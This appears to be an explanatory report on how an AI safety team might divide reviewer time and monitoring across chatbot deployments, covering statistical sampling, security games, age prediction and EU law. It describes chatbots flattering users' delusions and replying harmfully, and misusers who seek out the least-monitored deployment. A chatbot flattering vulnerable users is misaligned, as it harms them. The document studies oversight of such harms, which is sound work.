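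A lottery like OSHA's would be a way to find out that requires little change, because companies already leave most flags unread. A team could read the most urgent flags first, then choose at random among those that are close in priority. It would then compare outcomes for the users in the lottery whose flags it read with outcomes for those whose flags it didn't.

Suppose that 10 per cent of the flagged users in such a trial would later come to harm without review, and that review reduces that number by 9 per cent, as OSHA's inspections did for injuries. The trial would need about 17,000 users in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the 5 per cent significance level. At twenty reviewer-weeks a month, the reading would take less than two months. If only 1 per cent of flagged users would come to harm, the trial would need about 183,000 users in each group, and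 the reading would take a year and a half.

Measuring the outcome would be harder than random assignment. Employers have to record serious injuries, but nobody keeps a similar record of harm to chatbot users. The company could ask users to complete follow-up surveys, but people in the worst trouble might be the least likely to answer.

Repairs to the shared model would also distort the comparison. They help users in both groups, so the trial would underestimate the benefit of review. The trial would work best for measuring help that reaches one user at a time, such as an offer of a call with a counsellor. To measure the effect of a repair, a company could release it to a random half of users first and compare the rates of harmful replies in the two halves.

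## Allocating effort when risks are uncertain and people react

A trial of human review, like any study of h or v, uses reviewers' time to learn something instead of to avert harm directly. The value of information is the extra harm a team can avert because of what it has learned, so it depends on whether the findings could change what the team does.

Suppose the companion app's v is equally likely to be 10 or 50. The average is still 30, so the best division of the 20 weeks still gives the app 10.1 weeks, and it averts an average of 166.3 units a month. If the team knew the true value, it would give the app 2.8 weeks when v is 10 and 13.5 when v is 50, and avert an average of 176.2 units. Knowing v would therefore avert another 9.9 units a month, about as much as 1.9 extra reviewer-weeks would. A one-week study that settled the question would make up for the lost review time within the month.

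Suppose the coding tool's v is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. Even at 0.4, a week of repairs there would avert at most 2.4 units, and the team can avert more than twice that elsewhere. The team would spend no time on the coding tool in either case, so learning its v would not improve the allocation.

### Where to take samples

When a team reads conversations to estimate how often a model fails, it should take more of them from deployments that are large and whose results vary a lot. This is Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. If deployment i has $N_i$ conversations, and the standard deviation of the results within it is $S_i$, the number to sample is

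$$n_i \propto N_i S_i$$

Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) explain in *TS-Neyman* why taking each sample where it reduces the error most gives the best allocation for any budget. The part of the error that depends on the allocation is the sum of $N_i^2S_i^2/n_i$ over all deployments, and one more sample in deployment i reduces that sum by $N_i^2S_i^2/[n_i(n_i+1)]$.

Suppose one deployment has 900,000 conversations and fails in 1 per cent of them, while another has 100,000 and fails in 30 per cent. When each result is either a failure or not, S is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the failure rate. S is then 0.10 for the large deployment and 0.46 for the small one. The table compares four ways of dividing 1,000 labels, each of which is a reviewer's judgment of whether a reply was a failure. The standard errors are the typical error in each estimated rate, in percentage points.

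| Rule | Labels (large, small) | Error in overall rate | Error in large deployment's rate | Error in small deployment's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 900, 100 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 4.58 |
| Equal | 500, 500 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 2.05 |
| Neyman | 661, 339 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 2.49 |
| In proportion to S² | 45, 955 | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.48 |

Neyman allocation is best for estimating the overall rate, and sampling in proportion to size would need 63 per cent more labels to match it. But a team that wants to compare deployments may care more about the largest error in any one of them. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) shows that sampling in proportion to S² suits that purpose. The paper studies AI models that grade other models' answers and give the same answer a slightly different score each time. Its method, which estimates S² while collecting scores, matched the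 worst-case error of the closest practical alternative with about half as many queries.

A team estimating total harm has to include v. When harmful replies are rare and do v units of damage each, S is about v√h, so Neyman allocation samples in proportion to E × v × √h. For the four products, which share one hazard rate, the companion app gets 44 per cent of the sample, the assistant 29, the tutor 23 and the coding tool 4, even though the coding tool gets no repairs. If labels cost more in some deployments, the team should also divide each deployment's number by the square root of its cost per label. A deployment whose conversations take a clinician four times as long to judge, and so cost four times as much to label, gets half as many labels relative to the others.

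### When nobody knows the variance

S is unknown before sampling begins. *Position* (2025), a paper on grounding AI evaluations in a theory of capability, proposes asking a model each test question a few times to estimate S for that question, then dividing the remaining queries among the questions based on these estimates.

A small pilot can badly underestimate S. If a deployment fails in 1 per cent of conversations, a pilot of ten conversations will contain no failures nine times out of ten. The estimate of S is then zero, and the deployment gets no further samples. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) avoids this by adding half a success and half a failure to each pilot, so ten successes out of ten give an S of 0.21. This keeps every deployment in the sample, but it adds little information when failures are very rare. At one harmful reply per million conversations, all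 four products would almost certainly have no failures in their pilots and the same estimate of S, so the rule would divide the remaining labels by traffic alone.

Earlier research cited in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) found that Neyman allocation based on a small pilot can be less efficient than an equal split because the pilot's estimates are noisy. Morikawa and colleagues therefore keep a range of plausible variances for each group. Before each sample, their method draws one variance per group from that range and samples the group where error would fall most if the draws were correct. A group with few samples has a wide range, so its draw is sometimes high and the method samples it again. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments rated for toxicity, the method reduced mean squared error by about 7 to 14 per cent compared with equal allocation, while simpler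 rules that relied on a small pilot could do more than ten times worse than the ideal.

A smaller model can also replace a pilot. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, had a smaller model answer every test question ten times and grouped the questions by how much its answers disagreed. They used the disagreement to decide how many of the larger model's answers to label in each group. Across four benchmarks, this method needed 15 to 28 per cent fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same accuracy.

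The savings are modest partly because the method limits how unevenly it allocates labels. Liu and colleagues add 0.75 to each group's estimated S, which can't exceed 0.5, so no group gets more than 1.67 times as many labels per question as another. All their questions had answers that a computer could check. It is much harder to judge whether a reply has harmed a lonely user, and Liu and colleagues say that noisy judgments could hide the gains.

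### Investigating the doubtful cases

Measurement can also help a team decide whom to help or what to restrict. In *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation*, Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2026) consider a planner who has a risk score for everyone, can help only some people, and can check the true condition of a few before choosing. They prove that the planner should help the people with the highest scores without checking them, and check those with scores just below. The range of scores checked includes the cutoff the planner would have used without any checks.

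Suppose a monitor flags 300 users. A hundred have a 90 per cent chance of being in crisis, a hundred have a 50 per cent chance, and a hundred have a 10 per cent chance. Counsellors can call 150 people, and reviewers can read 50 users' full histories to find out which of those users are in crisis.

| Whose histories reviewers read | People in crisis who get a call |
|---|---|
| Nobody's | 115 |
| 50 users at 90 per cent | 117.5 |
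| 50 users at 50 per cent | 127.5 |
| 50 users at 10 per cent | 117.5 |

Checking the highest-risk users avoids only five calls, because nearly all of them need one. Checking the lowest-risk users finds only five people in crisis. Checking the middle group finds 25 people in crisis and avoids 25 calls.

In a test on landmine clearance in Granada, Colombia, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues assumed that teams could clear 10 per cent of the area and check at most another 10 per cent. Well-placed checks raised the share of contaminated places that their best risk model identified from 39 to 70 per cent. Random checks, used with a simpler model, raised the share only from 35 to 39 per cent.

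They also derive a rule for splitting one budget between checking and acting. If a check costs $c_s$ and an action costs $c_a$, the planner should act without checking when the risk exceeds

$$1-\frac{c_s}{c_a}$$

If a check takes one reviewer-week and an action takes five, the threshold is 80 per cent. A planner who does not have enough reviewer time to act on everyone above the threshold should not check anyone.

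The result assumes that a check always reveals the truth, but a reviewer who reads a chat history can still be wrong. The result also treats an unnecessary action as only a waste of money, but restricting a product can take away something its users value.

### Study one deployment, restrict another

A company can use the same reasoning to decide which deployments to restrict and which to study. Suppose it is considering turning off long-term memory, which lets a chatbot recall earlier conversations. It puts the chance that memory harms users at 90 per cent for the tutor, 50 per cent for the companion app and 5 per cent for the coding tool. With the costs above, and enough money to act, it should turn memory off in the tutor now and study the companion app. Studying the tutor would probably confirm what the company already believes, and teenagers would keep using the feature in the meantime.

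The team has more reason to investigate the coding tool when harms differ in size. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues assume that each person either needs help or doesn't, so a low score means there is little to find. Suppose instead that there is a 2 per cent chance that the coding tool's v is 10, perhaps because many users are in distress and never mention it, and a 98 per cent chance that it is 0. The average v is still 0.2 and the expected harm is 12 units, so the tool gets no repairs. But if the team learned that v was 10, the tool's expected harm would be 600 units, and the team would move most of its time there. Learning v is worth 7.3 units a month on average, almost as much as settling the doubt about the companion app.

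### How incident counts feed on themselves

A further problem with dividing time by past incidents is that a team mostly finds incidents where it looks. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this for software that sends police to areas with many recorded crimes. In the model, an urn contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day someone draws a ball, an officer patrols the matching area, and the ball goes back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes in too.

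If both areas have the same crime rate, the urn never learns this. Starting with one ball of each colour, the long-run share of patrols in area A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on early luck. If the crime rates are $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, and the urn holds $n_A$ and $n_B$ balls, the next new ball is for B with probability

$$\frac{n_B\lambda_B}{n_A\lambda_A+n_B\lambda_B}$$

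B's crime rate therefore counts twice, through the number of patrols B receives and through what each patrol finds. Ensign and colleagues prove that if the crime rate is 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, B eventually gets all the patrols.

"Eventually" can mean a very long time. If we ignore luck, $n_A$ grows as $n_B$ raised to the power $\lambda_A/\lambda_B$. In the 10 and 11 per cent case, after about 12 million patrols, B would still have only 78 per cent of them. But if B's rate were three times A's, B would have 99 per cent of the patrols by its thousandth recorded crime, despite having only 75 per cent of the crime.

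Reports from residents reduce the distortion because they arrive regardless of where the police are. If reports and discoveries count equally, and residents report crimes at the true rates, B's share in the three-to-one case settles at 82 per cent. Chatbot users' reports would help less, because misled users may not complain and, in the simulation by Cebrian and colleagues, neglected users reported less. But the urn model distorts the allocation even if nobody changes their behaviour.

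The same urn model would apply to a safety team that sent reviewers to the products with the most confirmed incidents and counted only the incidents those reviewers confirmed. The companion app could have the most confirmed incidents because reviewers checked it first.

Ensign and colleagues correct the urn by discarding some discoveries. If 90 per cent of patrols go to A, the police drop 90 per cent of the crimes they discover there and 10 per cent of those in B. Alternatively, they can keep every discovery and divide its weight by the chance that a patrol went there. In simulations based on drug crime in Oakland, California, the uncorrected urn sent every patrol to the busier of two areas, which should have received 56.7 per cent. The corrected urn came close to that share. The correction assumes that officers find crimes at the true rate wherever they go, and it might fail if they don't.

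### Keeping a random share

No correction works for a deployment that nobody checks. A company can help keep deployments from going unchecked by choosing a share of its checks at random, as the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does with tax audits. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, describe how the IRS audits about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year, in addition to those it selects as suspicious. The agency uses the random audits to estimate how much tax people underpay and to train a model that selects suspicious returns.

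Henderson and colleagues used past IRS data to test whether one system could both raise revenue and estimate underpayment across all taxpayers. Always auditing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment raised plenty of revenue but gave a badly biased estimate. Even a little random selection greatly reduced the bias, though it could not guarantee an unbiased estimate.

They then designed a method that can. It groups returns by predicted risk, chooses riskier groups more often, and picks returns at random within each group. Every return has a known chance of selection, so the IRS can weight each result by the inverse of that chance. The method brought in about as much money as the others, but its estimates varied more. Random audits also burden people who have done nothing wrong, which is a reason to keep the random share small.

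Reserving a share of reviews for randomly chosen flags would reduce harm coverage very little across the four products. Under the earlier plan for 10,000 flags, the team reads every flag from the tutor and the companion app, plus 3,000 from the assistant. The last 1,000 of the assistant's flags cover one unit of harm out of 233. The team could instead read 1,000 random flags from the coding tool, where it otherwise reads none.

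### How many random checks are enough

If each check has a probability p of finding a failure, and the checks are independent, n checks all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses this calculation to plan audits of whether staff at AI companies understand the research that AI systems do for them. The first two rows below match the paper's figures, and the others extend the calculation to rarer failures.

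| Failure rate | Checks for a 50 per cent chance | Checks for a 90 per cent chance | Checks for a 99 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10 per cent | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 1 per cent | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1 per cent | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

In the four-product example, one flagged reply in a thousand is harmful. A reviewer who reads 1,000 random flags a month from the coding tool has a 63 per cent chance of finding a harmful reply in the first month and a 95 per cent chance within three. Without the monitor's flags, the reviewer would be sampling from conversations in which one in a million fails, and would need to read about three million for a 95 per cent chance. Bodkin and colleagues likewise advise auditors to rely more on signs of risk when failures are rare. But reading flagged replies cannot reveal harm that the monitor never flags.

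Failures also need to be independent for these numbers to hold. If all the harmful replies went to a few users in long conversations, checking 1,000 conversations from 50 users would reveal much less than checking one conversation from each of 1,000 users. Finding a single failure shows that a problem exists but gives little information about how common it is.

### When misusers move

Someone who uses a model to write scam messages can switch to whichever deployment the team watches least. In the cases discussed so far, the team's choices did not affect where harm happened.

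A Stackelberg security game models this situation. A defender commits to a plan for protecting several targets with limited resources. An attacker learns the plan, but not where the defender will be at any given moment, and chooses one target to attack. Each side's payoff depends on which target the attacker chooses and whether the defender is covering it at the time.

Suppose a scammer can do 9 units of damage through the general assistant or 6 through the coding tool, but none through a deployment the team is watching. The team can watch only one at a time. If it always watches the assistant, the scammer uses the coding tool and does 6 units of damage. If it always watches the coding tool, the scammer uses the assistant and does 9.

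The team does better by choosing at random. If it watches the assistant with probability c, the scammer expects to do 9(1 − c) units of damage there and 6c through the coding tool. The best c makes these equal:

$$9(1-c)=6c \quad\Rightarrow\quad c=0.6$$

The scammer can then expect to do 3.6 units of damage through either deployment. The team's choice of when to watch each deployment has to be unpredictable, because if it watched the assistant for the first 60 per cent of every day, the scammer would learn to use it in the evening. A third deployment where misuse could do only 3 units of damage would need no coverage, because the scammer can already expect to do more through the other two.

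Penalties can reduce the amount of monitoring the team needs to deter a scammer. Suppose the scammer gains as much as the damage done but loses 12 units if caught. The scammer can no longer expect to gain once the team covers the assistant at least 43 per cent of the time and the coding tool at least 33 per cent, which leaves almost a quarter of the team's time free. But banning an account is a weak penalty if the scammer can quickly open another.

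### Security games for AI evaluation

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these games to assign reviewers to the fields in which people use AI, such as coding, medicine and law. A model might fail often in coding with minor consequences, and rarely in medicine but with more harm. The game would set a randomised allocation of people and weaker AI models across the fields, where these reviewers would red-team the model. The attacker could represent either a person looking for a lightly monitored field or uncertainty about where failures will occur.

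Kim and colleagues point to security games that have been used to schedule US air marshals, Coast Guard patrols and checks at Los Angeles airport. Their paper proposes using such games for AI but reports no experiments. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to set the payoffs to reflect rare disasters as well as average errors, or how to learn attackers' preferences from a limited record of attacks. The game would also have to represent the different kinds of mistakes that human and AI reviewers make. The games assume a very capable attacker, and Kim and colleagues suggest studying weaker, more realistic ones.

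Modeling uncertainty as an attacker is questionable when the harm is accidental. A lonely person doesn't choose a chatbot because nobody is monitoring it. Suppose harmful replies do 9 units of accidental damage in one deployment and 6 in another, and monitoring a deployment prevents all the damage there. The table compares this case with the scammer's, in which the scammer chooses between the same two amounts.

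| Coverage (first deployment, second deployment) | Accidental harm left (units) | Damage by a scammer who moves (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent, 0 per cent | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 60 per cent, 40 per cent | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| 50 per cent, 50 per cent | 7.5 | 4.5 |

For accidental harm, the team should watch the first deployment all the time, because randomising would leave another 1.2 units of harm. For the scammer, watching one deployment all the time allows two-thirds more damage than the best random plan. A team facing both should therefore set coverage for misuse and accidents separately, if it can use the flags to tell them apart.

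Vulnerable users may move to another product when a company restricts the one they use, even though they don't move to avoid monitoring. If the companion app limits late-night conversations, some of its users may have those conversations with the general assistant instead. The team should then subtract any resulting harm to those users from the harm that the limit prevents in the app.

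## Total harm, the worst-off users and the privacy of vulnerable people

Every allocation so far has aimed to avert the most total harm, which leaves the small pilot for people in crisis with no repairs. A conversation there carries 400 times the expected harm of one in the general assistant. But the pilot has only 1,000 conversations a month, so the team would not start repair work there until it had about 200 reviewer-weeks a month.

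### The argument for leaving the pilot alone

The reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A unit of harm is equally bad whoever suffers it.
2. It makes sense to add up harms to different people, so many small harms can outweigh a few large ones.
3. The team should choose the allocation that leaves the smallest total.
4. A week of repairs averts less than 0.04 units in the pilot and about 5.4 units in any of the three most harmful products.
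5. Therefore the team should spend no time repairing the pilot.

The fourth premise is arithmetic, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of the first three. Prioritarians reject the first because they think a harm matters more when it befalls someone already badly off. This goes further than assigning a high v, which only means that the same reply does more damage to a vulnerable person. Someone who thinks that no number of rude remarks is as bad as a suicide rejects the second. The third fails if a company that invites people in crisis to use a product owes each of them some protection, however few they are.

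The best reply to all three is that the harm prevented elsewhere would also have happened to someone. If the team moves a week of monitoring from the companion app to the pilot, the app's lonely users lose more than the pilot's users in crisis gain.

### Weights, minimums and caps

Extra weight for the worst off changes the quantity to be minimised:

$$\sum_i w_i H_i e^{-k_i m_i},\qquad w_i=\left(\frac{h_i v_i}{h_0 v_0}\right)^{\alpha}$$

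Here $h_0v_0$ is the expected harm per conversation in the general assistant, and α sets how strongly the team favours people at high risk, with 0 giving everyone the same weight. With an α of 0.5, the weights are about 5.5 for the companion app, 6.3 for the tutor and 20 for the pilot. The best allocation then gives the companion app 12.4 weeks, the tutor 7.6, and the assistant and the pilot none. It averts 149.2 units of harm instead of 166.3. The weights help vulnerable people in products that have many of them, but the pilot receives time only when α exceeds about 1.9, at which point a unit of harm there counts roughly 80,000 times as much as a unit in the assistant.

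A minimum level of coverage protects small deployments directly. If every deployment must get at least $m_{\min}$ weeks, the earlier solution becomes

$$m_i=\max\left(m_{\min},\ \frac{1}{k_i}\ln\frac{k_iH_i}{\lambda}\right)$$

with λ again set so that the weeks add up to 20.

| Minimum (weeks) | Assistant | Companion app | Tutor | Coding tool | Pilot | Harm averted (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
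| None | 6.1 | 10.1 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 166.3 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 9.4 | 3.2 | 1 | 1 | 156.2 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 8.8 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 145.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 112.9 |

With a one-week minimum for every deployment, the team averts 10.1 fewer units of harm a month, or 6 per cent less than it could. About half of that loss comes from the week spent on the coding tool, whose users face the least risk, so a company could avoid that half by guaranteeing time only to deployments with a high v. But it would then rely on its estimates of v, and part of the reason for a minimum everywhere is that those estimates may be wrong.

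Reading the pilot's conversations would protect it with much less work than repairs would. At one flag per thousand conversations, the pilot produces about one flag a month, and reviewers could read every conversation in two reviewer-weeks. Repairs are poor value there because the pilot is so small, but its size also makes full coverage easy. A company that wants a minimum should therefore set it as a share of each deployment's flags, and set it in reviewer-weeks only for products too large to read in full.

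The third alternative caps the risk that remains after the team has done its work. If c is the highest acceptable expected harm per conversation, then

$$h_iv_ie^{-k_im_i}\le c\quad\Rightarrow\quad m_i\ge\frac{1}{k_i}\ln\frac{h_iv_i}{c}$$

With the pilot excluded, a cap of 25 units of harm per million conversations raises the tutor's share from 3.8 weeks to 4.7 and increases total harm by only 0.3 units. A cap of 15 increases total harm by 13.5 units, and a cap of 10 would take almost 25 weeks, more than the team has. The pilot alone would need 28 weeks to get down to 25 units, so under that cap the company would have to redesign or close it. Weights and minimums never force that choice. Closing the pilot could send people in crisis to the general assistant, which might serve them worse.

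In its most extreme form, concern for the worst off means reducing the highest risk regardless of the effect on everyone else. The team would then spend all 20 weeks on the pilot. The pilot's risk would fall from 400 to 54 units per million conversations, still the highest of the five deployments, and the team would avert 0.35 of the 342 units of harm.

All these rules use averages for a deployment, but someone with 30 conversations a week faces ten times the risk of someone with three, if each conversation is equally dangerous to both. To cap the risk any one person faces, a company has to know something about each person.

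### Many people at small risk

*Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) contrasts two strategies for preventing disease. The high-risk strategy is to find susceptible people and protect them individually, as when doctors screen for high blood pressure and prescribe tablets. The population strategy is to lower everyone's risk by changing what makes the disease common.

Rose saw advantages in the first approach. The treatment suits the person, patient and doctor are both motivated, and the effort goes where the benefit is likely to be largest. But a large number of people at small risk may produce more cases than a small number at high risk, as he illustrated with Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 had a risk of 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 78 per cent of the births and 51 per cent of the affected babies. Mothers aged 40 or over had a risk at least 18 times as high but only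 13 per cent of the affected babies.

Prediction was also weak. In a British heart disease project, the 2 per cent of men with both early signs of heart disease and other risk factors had 12 per cent of the heart attacks over five years. Even in that group, 78 per cent had no heart attack.

*Economic and social determinants of disease*, Marmot's 2001 commentary on Rose, uses dirty water as an example. Studying why some children in a village fall ill might lead to advice to boil water, while studying why one village has more illness than another might lead to a clean supply. Similarly, if a chatbot flatters its users' delusions, its developer could either watch for users who are losing touch with reality or train the model to stop flattering anyone.

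A rough condition shows when changing the model is better. Let s be the share of harm that falls on high-risk users, d the share of that harm the monitor finds in time, and g the share of what it finds that help can prevent. Watching those users averts a fraction s × d × g of the total. A change to the model that removes a fraction f of everyone's harm averts more if

$$f>s\,d\,g$$

In the general assistant with two groups of users and a single hazard rate, the vulnerable tenth of users suffered 55 per cent of the harm. If the monitor detects half of that harm and help prevents half of what is detected, monitoring prevents about 14 per cent of all harm. A model change that cut everyone's harm by 15 per cent would prevent slightly more, before counting costs and side effects. The model change has a greater advantage when prediction is poor, because it also protects people whom no monitor would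 have picked out, such as the simulated users who all started out identical and spiralled anyway.

A model change that prevents 15 units of harm a month across 100 million conversations does more harm than good if its side effects cause more than 0.15 units of harm per million conversations. Rose cites a trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved, although fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 a year. He was therefore more willing to presume a measure safe if it removes a harmful exposure than if it adds a new protection. Training a model to flatter less seems to remove a harmful exposure, while making it refuse to discuss grief with anyone seems to add a new protection.

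Xu and colleagues object to blanket restrictions. Companion chatbots have helped some isolated people, including students with suicidal thoughts who had nobody else to talk to, and a blanket restriction takes that help away. Users may also move to openly available models or role-play sites, where harm continues but the company can't see it. Monitoring a few users is the better choice when harm falls mostly on people the company can identify, or when every known fix makes the product worse for everyone else.

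Rose thought the two strategies rarely had to compete, though he prioritized finding and controlling underlying causes. For a team with 20 weeks, they do compete. Repairing the shared model is the purest form of the population strategy.

### Guessing who is under 18

Age prediction is the clearest example of a company inferring each user's vulnerability. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, published in January 2026, a model uses how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how usage changes over time and what age the user gave. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a person discusses. If the model predicts that someone is probably under 18, OpenAI automatically moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens, even if its owner gave an adult's date of birth. This version, launched in August 2026, restricts content such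 as romantic role-play and unhealthy dieting.

OpenAI admits that its age predictions can be wrong but does not appear to have published an error rate. In the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is safer for teens* (2026), Ryan McBain, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, complained that the launch materials left out the most important figure, the proportion of teenagers the system correctly identifies. The only public figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report, relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which said the system at times classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million people. The figure appears to date from before the teen version launched, and the system may have improved since.

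A test published on 7 October 2026 suggests that ChatGPT still misses some obvious cases. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers registered accounts as adults and then behaved like teenagers. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an 'unacceptable risk' to young users* reports that they sent 982 prompts over a week, mentioning homework and puberty and sometimes saying that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but none of the accounts switched to the teen version. This is strong evidence that stating an age does not trigger the switch quickly. The test does not measure how often real teenagers are missed, and their accounts have months of history for the model to use. The institute is partly funded by companies whose products it evaluates, but says that it keeps full control over its findings.

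The system can also mistake adults for minors. No rate is public for this error either, but even a low one would affect many people because most users are adults. Suppose ChatGPT has 900 million adult users and 100 million minors, and the system correctly identifies 88 per cent of the minors but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the adults. It would then put 88 million minors and 45 million adults in the teen version, so about a third of the people there would be adults. Flagging fewer adults would mean missing more minors.

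A misclassified adult can verify their age by sending a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI says that it never receives these, that it stops predicting a person's age after verification, and that Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days. Verification is not open to every account, but adults moved to the teen version by an updated prediction can use it at any time. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who resent having to hand over more personal details to correct the chatbot's mistake. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reported that OpenAI, when it announced its plans, had called ID checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one.

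Other companies' age checks have also made mistakes. YouTube's system wrongly flagged many adults, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026). Roblox uses face scans to control access to chat, and McBain describes a boy who passed as over 21 after drawing wrinkles and stubble on his face with a marker.

Age is also an easy case, because a passport can settle a dispute about someone's date of birth. A company that inferred that users were lonely or losing touch with reality would make errors, and the users it misjudged would have no comparable document to prove it wrong.

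Finding vulnerable users helps only if they get better treatment. The Indian Express reports that in the institute's matched tests of prompts that called for crisis resources, ChatGPT referred users to a hotline 33 per cent of the time before the teen version launched and 23 per cent afterwards. Other changes to the model over those weeks could account for the drop. Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* reports that OpenAI disputes the assessment, saying much of the testing may have happened before parental controls were fully active. The institute replied that it had confirmed the launch with OpenAI beforehand.

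### What a record of vulnerability could be used for

A list of grieving or lonely users would help a safety team, but sellers could also use it to market to them, and thieves could use it to scam them. The company could use it to keep people talking, since users who depend on a chatbot are likely to come back. OpenAI currently uses its age predictions to turn off advertising for teenagers, but the same predictions would work just as well for targeting ads at them if the policy changed.

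A company doesn't need such a list to divide a monthly budget. A model can rate each conversation, add the rating to a count for the deployment and then delete it. Differential privacy, a standard method for publishing statistics, protects the count further by adding random noise, so nobody can tell from the result whether it includes a particular conversation. A common version draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, where a smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, the count is off by ten on average.

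Aggregate analysis is least informative about small deployments. If one conversation in 300 involves a severely vulnerable user, as on Claude.ai, the companion app's count would be almost 17,000, and an error of ten from the added noise would be negligible. A customer's application with 1,000 conversations would have a count of about three, which is smaller than that error. Aggregate analysis also requires the most noise to protect heavy users, because hiding a person who has 30 conversations takes 30 times as much noise as hiding one conversation.

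Testing can be done without personal data. Kempermann and colleagues recommend assessing answers against a range of invented user profiles, so that a company could see how its products treat an indebted, isolated person without identifying a real one.

### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 5*(1)(b) of the AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation" when the aim or effect is to materially distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban is meant to preserve people's ability to make autonomous decisions. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* passes the ban on to its customers.

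The ban covers only the exploitation of a vulnerability. Other law, such as data protection rules, governs keeping a record of one. A company that just fails to monitor a small product for vulnerable people is not exploiting them. Grief and loneliness are not on the ban's list of vulnerabilities, and it is unclear how often they would count as a "specific social situation".

Article 7(2) of the EU AI Act sets out what the European Commission must consider before adding uses of AI to the Act's high-risk list. The factors include how widely people use a system and whether those it could harm are in a vulnerable position, but the Act gives no formula for combining exposure and vulnerability.

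The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the risk management rules for systems already on the high-risk list. Under paragraph 9, providers must consider whether a system is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18 and, "as appropriate, other vulnerable groups". Paragraph 5 requires the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, to be acceptable, which resembles a cap on risk but sets no number. None of the three articles specifies how a company should divide effort among its products, and a provider could meet the duty to consider vulnerable groups without assigning any extra reviewers to them.

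### Targeting users or stopping at the deployment

The argument for targeting individual users is that harm falls unevenly within a product. The general assistant has an average v of 1, but a tenth of its conversations have a v of 5.5. In the earlier flag-reading plan, reviewers read 3,000 of the assistant's flags, which cover 3 units of harm. If they knew which flags came from the vulnerable group and read only those, they would cover 16.5 units in the same time.

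Imperfect labels reduce the gain. Suppose a classifier correctly labels half of the vulnerable group's conversations and wrongly labels a tenth of everyone else's. The labelled conversations then have an average v of 2.3, and 3,000 flags cover 6.9 units. That still more than doubles the harm covered in the assistant, but it raises the plan's overall coverage by less than 2 per cent, from 233 units to 237. To achieve this, the company labels 14 million conversations a month as coming from vulnerable people, and 9 million of those labels are wrong.

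This favours using only deployment averages to decide where the team spends its weeks. The labels add little because the averages already put the tutor and the companion app first, and those two contain most of the harm the team has time to cover. The case for using the labels would be stronger at a company with only one large product, because deployment averages can't help it choose where to look within that product.

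The argument is different during a conversation, because a system has to notice that someone is in crisis to respond well. Xu and colleagues propose two limits. First, the system should infer only what it needs for the response. For example, it can decline to confirm a persecutory belief without deciding whether the user has psychosis. Second, it should discard its assessment when the situation ends, because keeping the label treats a passing condition as permanent.

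The second limit conflicts with their point that unhealthy attachment forms gradually and shows only across conversations. A system that discards each assessment will miss it, just as it would miss the early weeks of a delusional spiral. But a system that relies on history can miss danger in a new account. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents produced no alerts when testers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced alerts.

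A company could respond to an explicit crisis at once and keep records of weaker signs for a limited time, say 30 days, in a store that its advertising and product teams cannot access. It could then notice a user becoming steadily more isolated over a month without keeping a record of a bereavement for years. No company appears to have published a test of how much harm monitoring would miss under such a time limit.
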